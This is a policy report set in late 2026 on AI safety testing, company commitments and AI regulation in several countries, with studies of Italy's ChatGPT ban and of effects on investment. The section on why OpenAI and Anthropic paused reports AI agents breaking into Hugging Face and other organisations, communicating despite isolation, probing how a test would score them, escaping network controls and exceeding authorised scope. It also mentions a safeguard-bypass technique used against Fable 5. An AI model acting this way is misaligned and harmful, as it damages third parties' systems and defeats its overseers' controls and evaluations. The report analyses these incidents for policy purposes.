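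The AI Security Institute has also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the hacking ability of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The 30 days in the June order are between a seventh and a quarter of the current gap, so trusted partners get a somewhat useful head start on repairing their systems. But once an open model has similar abilities, no agreement with an American company can restrict access to them, which limits what testing before release can achieve.

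By November 2026 the American center CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had kept a low profile on safety testing during a year of serious incidents, according to the Associated Press. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports had stopped. Some of its work still reaches the public through companies. In October Scale, a company that makes tests and training data for AI, published the first benchmark from a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark should help government agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other researchers can use a benchmark, but it doesn't tell them what CAISI found when it tested a particular unreleased model.

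Silence also makes it harder to credit CAISI, because the public might not learn that it had persuaded a company to delay a dangerous model.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack. It reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

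Several pauses followed. The table also includes the two June launches, and shows what public accounts give as the trigger in each case.

| Event in 2026 | What came before it | Who raised the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 suspended, June | A technique for getting past its safeguards | Amazon |
| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 companies, June | OpenAI showed officials the model | The US government |
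| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, August | The Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training, August | Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests | Anthropic |
| OpenAI paused its most capable models' use of tools, September | An agent got past network controls during training | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's release shelved, September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI |

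In August, Axios described the first OpenAI pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and Anthropic announced its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. For the wider September pause, Press Trust of India reported the trigger given in the table, while the Associated Press tied it to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Both explanations involve incidents rather than a government test.

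The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clear. OpenAI shelved the model because of its own safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarized in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. AISI's results for the previous Astra came out the same day, 28 September, and showed the same kind of fault, a model going beyond what it had permission to do. OpenAI may well have known those results earlier, because AISI had tested that model before its release on 3 September. The British test could therefore have made OpenAI more careful about the next version. The evidence for this is weak, and the report mentions only internal tests. OpenAI has credited government testers when their findings led to fixes, so its silence here counts slightly against the idea. And if OpenAI did know the British results before 3 September, they didn't prevent the release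 of the earlier model.

The timing of the accidents suggests why government tests played such a small part. Testing agreements concentrate on models that are nearly ready for release, but the Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, and the September incident happened during training. An official who examined the finished model a month before its release would have been too late for either. The AI Security Institute acknowledged in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Intervening when a medicine goes on sale is sensible because a pill in a laboratory harms few people, but an AI agent connected to the internet can do damage before it has any customers.

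Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which would allow earlier scrutiny. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit what these evaluators see and can stop using them. In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role this arrangement leaves for government testers.

### Did companies keep their promises?

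Nearly all of this testing is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies keep their promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made commitments to the White House, including to test their models before release and to protect the model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on eight commitments, using what each company had made public. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

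The scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company might protect its weights well but score zero because it says nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A company could also publish a good policy and ignore it. The study is better evidence that outsiders can't check most of these promises than that companies have broken them.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to that. Access improved later that year, when the first agreements signed by CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, gave American officials a formal right to see new models. The two institutes also began joint tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024,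 companies promised to publish a policy on severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Twenty companies had signed by then, and METR found in March 2025 that 12 of them had published policies.

Companies have kept some promises late. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without full safety information. Google published that information in stages over the few weeks after the release. Such a delay matters more for AI than for most products because millions of people may already be using the model when the information appears.

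In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Six months later Anthropic paused some of its riskier training after its models had broken into other organisations' computers. The pledge can't explain this pause, because Anthropic had already dropped it.

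The newest commitments mostly involve the American government. In June, after the Fable suspension, Anthropic promised designated officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. Anthropic did not break this promise when it declined to give AISI a model in September, because the promise covered only American agencies. Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord on 29 September, but his administration has not said how it will monitor whether they comply.

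## Have early AI rules and institutions lasted, and do countries now differ?

The broadest American commitment on AI safety, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump repealed it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The testing institute that Biden's government set up at about the same time is still open, under its third name. The EU's AI Act has also survived, though its most demanding duties have not started. Countries now differ a lot in what they legally require of AI developers, but it is much harder to show that these requirements have changed investment, public trust or the number of accidents.

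### The American order and the institute that outlived it

Biden's order directed federal agencies to write AI standards and required companies training the largest models to tell the government how they had tested them. A Cato Institute essay objects that the order promised extensive reporting requirements but left much of the framework undefined, and that a change this large should come from Congress. Because Congress never put the requirements into law, a president could end them by signing another order, and that is how they ended.

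The repeal didn't close the institute, which the Commerce Department had placed inside its standards agency, NIST. In June 2025 the new administration renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had by then ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

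The center has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so Britain spends roughly sixty times as much as a share of its economy.

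In November the Associated Press also reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and money. The critics' worry is more serious, because no law protects the center's independence and, now that it has stopped publishing its research, outsiders could not tell if someone had softened a finding.

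### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, which CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, lists from the White House statement. The table combines the controls and the deadlines.

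| Layer | What the companies promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

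Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The companies also hire the auditors who will judge them. Publicly listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires them to have one and punishes false accounts.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of American self-regulation. The accord leaves open whether its measures should become law. Its promise to stop models from entering computer systems in unintended ways came only after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed break-ins or similar incidents.

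### Britain's institute without a law

Britain's institute has had fewer difficulties. A Conservative government founded it in November 2023, and the Labour government elected the following July kept it, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Labour had promised to place legal requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but by December 2026 Britain still had no such law.

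Funding has let the institute keep its experts and equipment but hasn't given it a right to see any model. The institute's success may even have weakened the case for a law. In the 1970s, American scientists arguing against a statute on genetic engineering could point to the NIH guidelines, and British ministers can similarly point to an institute that already tests models by agreement.

### Europe postpones the hardest part

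The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* sets out the timetable as amended by a 2026 regulation.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
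| High-risk uses, such as deciding who gets public services | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, whereas a drug company needs a regulator's approval before selling a medicine.

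In December 2026 those powers were four months old. The Commission took about two years to reach its preliminary view on TikTok's addictive design, so the lack of a major AI case by then would be weak evidence about whether the law works.

The high-risk duties were delayed partly because the technical standards that companies would follow weren't ready. Industry had also been complaining for years, and the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned in 2024 that heavy regulation was holding back European technology. Other critics think the Act is too weak. Eguiluz and colleagues, who defend it, cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's view that loopholes may undermine enforcement. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology*, published by the Spanish research foundation Funcas in January 2026, argued that postponement would weaken the "Brussels effect", in which companies worldwide adopt EU rules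 to sell in Europe. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that it is too soon to test whether the AI Act has this effect, and that the effect will probably be smaller than its supporters expect.

### The American states

California tried first to regulate the most capable models. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

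One of the bill's weaknesses was its definition of the models it covered. Training a model had to cost more than $100 million and use more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, points out that the two tests were roughly equivalent in 2024 but that computing keeps getting cheaper. It cites a projection that 10²⁶ calculations would cost about $31 million by 2029, down from $155 million in 2024. At that price, a developer could use about three times the computing threshold before the bill covered the model. A state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but not the dollar one.

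An earlier version of the bill would also have covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. Legislators removed that clause after technology firms and trade groups objected. Newsom then vetoed the bill partly because it did not cover smaller models that could be dangerous, a gap that the industry's lobbying had helped create.

A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026). Illinois, which regulated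 AI in video job interviews in 2019, has since added rules on other uses. Since January 2026 its employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate, and a separate 2025 law bars companies from offering therapy by chatbot.

Broader laws have done worse. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk uses of AI in February 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it because of the burden on small firms. A similar bill in Connecticut failed in 2024 and again in 2025, according to *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* by Engine, a lobby group for startups. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect.

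States also copy one another. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports preliminary results showing that a state is more likely to pass AI laws if its neighbours have. A comparison between a state that regulates AI and its neighbour will therefore probably stop being useful within a few years. The same research finds that Texas, Maryland and Georgia passed the most AI legislation over five years, 43 laws between them, while California did not make the top ten. This count gives a law creating a study committee the same weight as SB 53.

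Federal politicians have tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. New York enacted its AI law eight days later. In a poll of 1,022 registered voters, nearly three in five opposed a moratorium on state rules, according to Technical.ly's *The state of state AI*.

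### China's rules for each kind of service

China regulated AI one service at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and its rules on deepfakes in January 2023. Rules on generative AI followed in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Companies offering a chatbot to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

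China's registration system is the closest any large country has come to pre-market approval for chatbots. It delayed some products. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. But officials had softened the draft rules before finalizing them, for example by exempting research and tools that companies use only internally. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones of a few months earlier. The rules didn't stop Chinese companies from catching up, though they might have progressed faster without them.

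Much of the Chinese assessment checks political content. A chatbot could pass it and still help someone break into a computer, so we can learn little from China's early attention about whether British or American tests prevent accidents.

### What differs and what doesn't

The table compares the legal duties on developers of the most capable models in December 2026.

| Place | Main duty | Maximum fine |
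|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | None specific to AI; voluntary accord and testing | None |
| California | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Similar, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Britain | None specific to AI; voluntary testing | None |
| European Union | Document models; test the largest and reduce their risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
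| China | Security assessment and registration before public launch | Set mostly by data and cybersecurity laws |

General laws have had more visible effects than these AI laws so far. Italy's data protection authority took ChatGPT offline for four weeks in 2023, and American export controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline for 18 days in 2026. Neither government used a law written for AI. Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard by about four months in 2023, and Meta delayed its AI assistant there in 2024, both after the Irish data protection authority raised privacy concerns. The Italian authority also fined OpenAI €15 million under privacy law in 2024, which OpenAI challenged in court.

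This pattern makes it misleading to call the United States simply unregulated. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, quoted in Technical.ly, argues that the Trump administration is using investment, ownership, research funding and immigration controls to concentrate power over AI instead of giving it up. The Fable 5 suspension fits her description, since developers in the United States have few written duties but can suddenly lose their market.

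Business use of AI varies widely among EU countries, and the AI Act can't explain the differences because it applies to all of them. The EU's statistics office found that in 2025 about 42% of Danish firms with ten or more employees used AI, compared with about 5% of Romanian ones.

Public trust in AI doesn't match differences in law either. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 39% of Americans and 36% of Dutch people thought that AI products did more good than harm. In China 83% did, though people there may be less willing to criticise something their government promotes. Americans do seem to want rules, since nearly all of them favoured some in a Gallup poll cited by Technical.ly.

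Accidents are even harder to compare between countries. The best-documented ones of 2026 involved American companies, but those companies also run many of the most capable systems and chose to disclose what happened. Reporting laws will raise the number of reported accidents in California and New York even if nothing gets worse. California's law defines a critical incident mostly by death, injury or the risk of catastrophe, so a break-in by AI agents that injures nobody may not count, although such break-ins led to most of the year's pauses in training.

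### Italy's ChatGPT block

Italy's block of ChatGPT in April 2023 is the closest thing to an experiment on restricting generative AI. It came without warning, ended when OpenAI addressed the privacy regulator's concerns, and did not affect similar countries. Economists have used it for difference-in-differences studies, but their results conflict.

Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote two of these studies. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. A year later the economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before and after the ban began.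 Experienced programmers' total output showed no systematic change. Less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT, with a roughly 10% higher chance of recording any output in the first two working days. The economists suggest that beginners lose time to chatbot mistakes they can't easily spot.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, a period that included the whole ban. Losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, mainly among beginners, and cut the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When the ban ended, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

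The longer study is better suited to work that takes weeks, since a four-day study can miss a delay in finishing a project. But over a longer period, other differences between countries can also affect the result. Italy had a public holiday on 25 April that France did not, and that day was 5% of the ban's twenty working days, close to the size of the estimated effect. The result depends on how well the comparison adjusts for holidays. Programmers could also get round the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, or use GitHub's own AI assistant, which stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such switching and think it made little difference.

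Investors reacted strongly to the ban. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. According to Mirova's summary of the same title, companies more exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse than their matches during the ban. Younger and smaller companies suffered more.

A month without ChatGPT can't explain a fall that large. If a company's shares sell for 15 times its yearly profit, earning nothing for a month would cost it about 0.6% of its value. Investors must have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation, or something else must have hurt these companies at the same time. In that sense, the share prices are better evidence about the cost of unpredictable regulation than about the value of ChatGPT.

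None of these studies measures early attention in the usual sense. The Italian authority removed a product that people were already using, without first testing it or writing rules for it.

### Did the rules deter investment?

The case that early rules deter investment rests on the fact that European AI companies attract far less private money than American ones. Startups have also warned that they may move to places with simpler rules. Levine (2025) makes a similar argument about the hundreds of AI bills in American states in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a Cato Institute paper. Most of those bills never became law, but companies may still spend money preparing for them.

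Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* describes a 2025 survey in which a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not. The App Association, an industry group that campaigns against what it calls Europe's "regulate first, innovate later" approach, commissioned the survey. The developers mostly blamed data handling and safety checks. Most of the AI Act's duties hadn't begun at the time, so privacy law probably accounts for many of these changes.

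Europe's funding gap also has older causes. European Generation attributes it to fragmented capital markets, a shortage of money for growing companies, and dependence on foreign chips and cloud computing. Britain offers a rough check on whether the AI Act explains the gap, because it has no such law and is still far behind the United States. In 2024 private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies and $4.5 billion into British ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Per person, American companies received about five times as much.

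A comparison over time should work better, but the timing of the AI Act makes one difficult. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later. AI companies now receive nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), and much of that money went to a few American companies. Researchers who compare Europe and the United States before and after 2021 will attribute the effects of this boom to the Act unless they find a way to separate the two.

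Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, avoided part of this problem by studying only AI in health care. They tracked device approvals, patent filings and venture funding over six years and found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act's announcement, except that OECD data showed different averages inside and outside the EU. That difference may have existed before the announcement. Medical devices were also already heavily regulated, so the Act added less for their makers than for companies selling recruitment software.

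Privacy law has a longer record. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) charts monthly deals before and after the General Data Protection Regulation. American investors made about 200 deals a month in American ventures in 2014 and about 350 after the law took effect in 2018, while their deals in EU ventures fell from around 80 to 50. This suggests the law deterred some investors. But European investors also made fewer deals in American ventures, so money for startups may have become scarcer in Europe for other reasons too.

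The evidence that rules help investment is also weak. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI regulation needn't slow innovation, and cites a mathematical model in which minimal regulation never serves consumers best. It also presents answers to a survey question about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, as early data on AI. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors named clear rules as the main driver of growth.

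The studies suggest that the rules have hardly been tried. The EU has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, New York's law starts in 2027, and the EU's high-risk duties start later still. Research published so far measures what companies expected from the rules. Expectations can deter investment years before a duty applies, but they can also be wrong. For example, a company that budgeted for the high-risk duties to start on time would have been wrong, because they were delayed.

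### Why some commitments lasted

Commitments written into statute take longer to undo. Trump ended Biden's order in a day, while the EU needed a proposal, months of negotiation and votes by its governments and Parliament just to postpone part of the AI Act. But both testing institutes survived a change of governing party without a statute, and Britain's stayed in good condition because it kept its funding.

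Industry support helped the American center. OpenAI asked policymakers this year to give the center more money and backing. A company may prefer one expert tester in Washington to fifty sets of state rules, and may benefit from saying that the government has examined its product. This kind of support helps an institution last but doesn't make it strict, and the same is true of the accord.

The AI laws that started on schedule mainly bind a few very large companies, as SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models do. Legislators postponed or abandoned the ones that would have reached thousands of ordinary businesses, including Europe's high-risk duties and the bills in Virginia and Connecticut. Callander's account of political power predicts this pattern, because many small employers make a more sympathetic lobby than a few rich firms. SB 1047 is an exception, since it also covered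 only the largest developers but failed. The main difference between it and SB 53 was that SB 53 required companies to publish and follow their own safety plans instead of meeting a standard that the state could enforce against a dangerous model.
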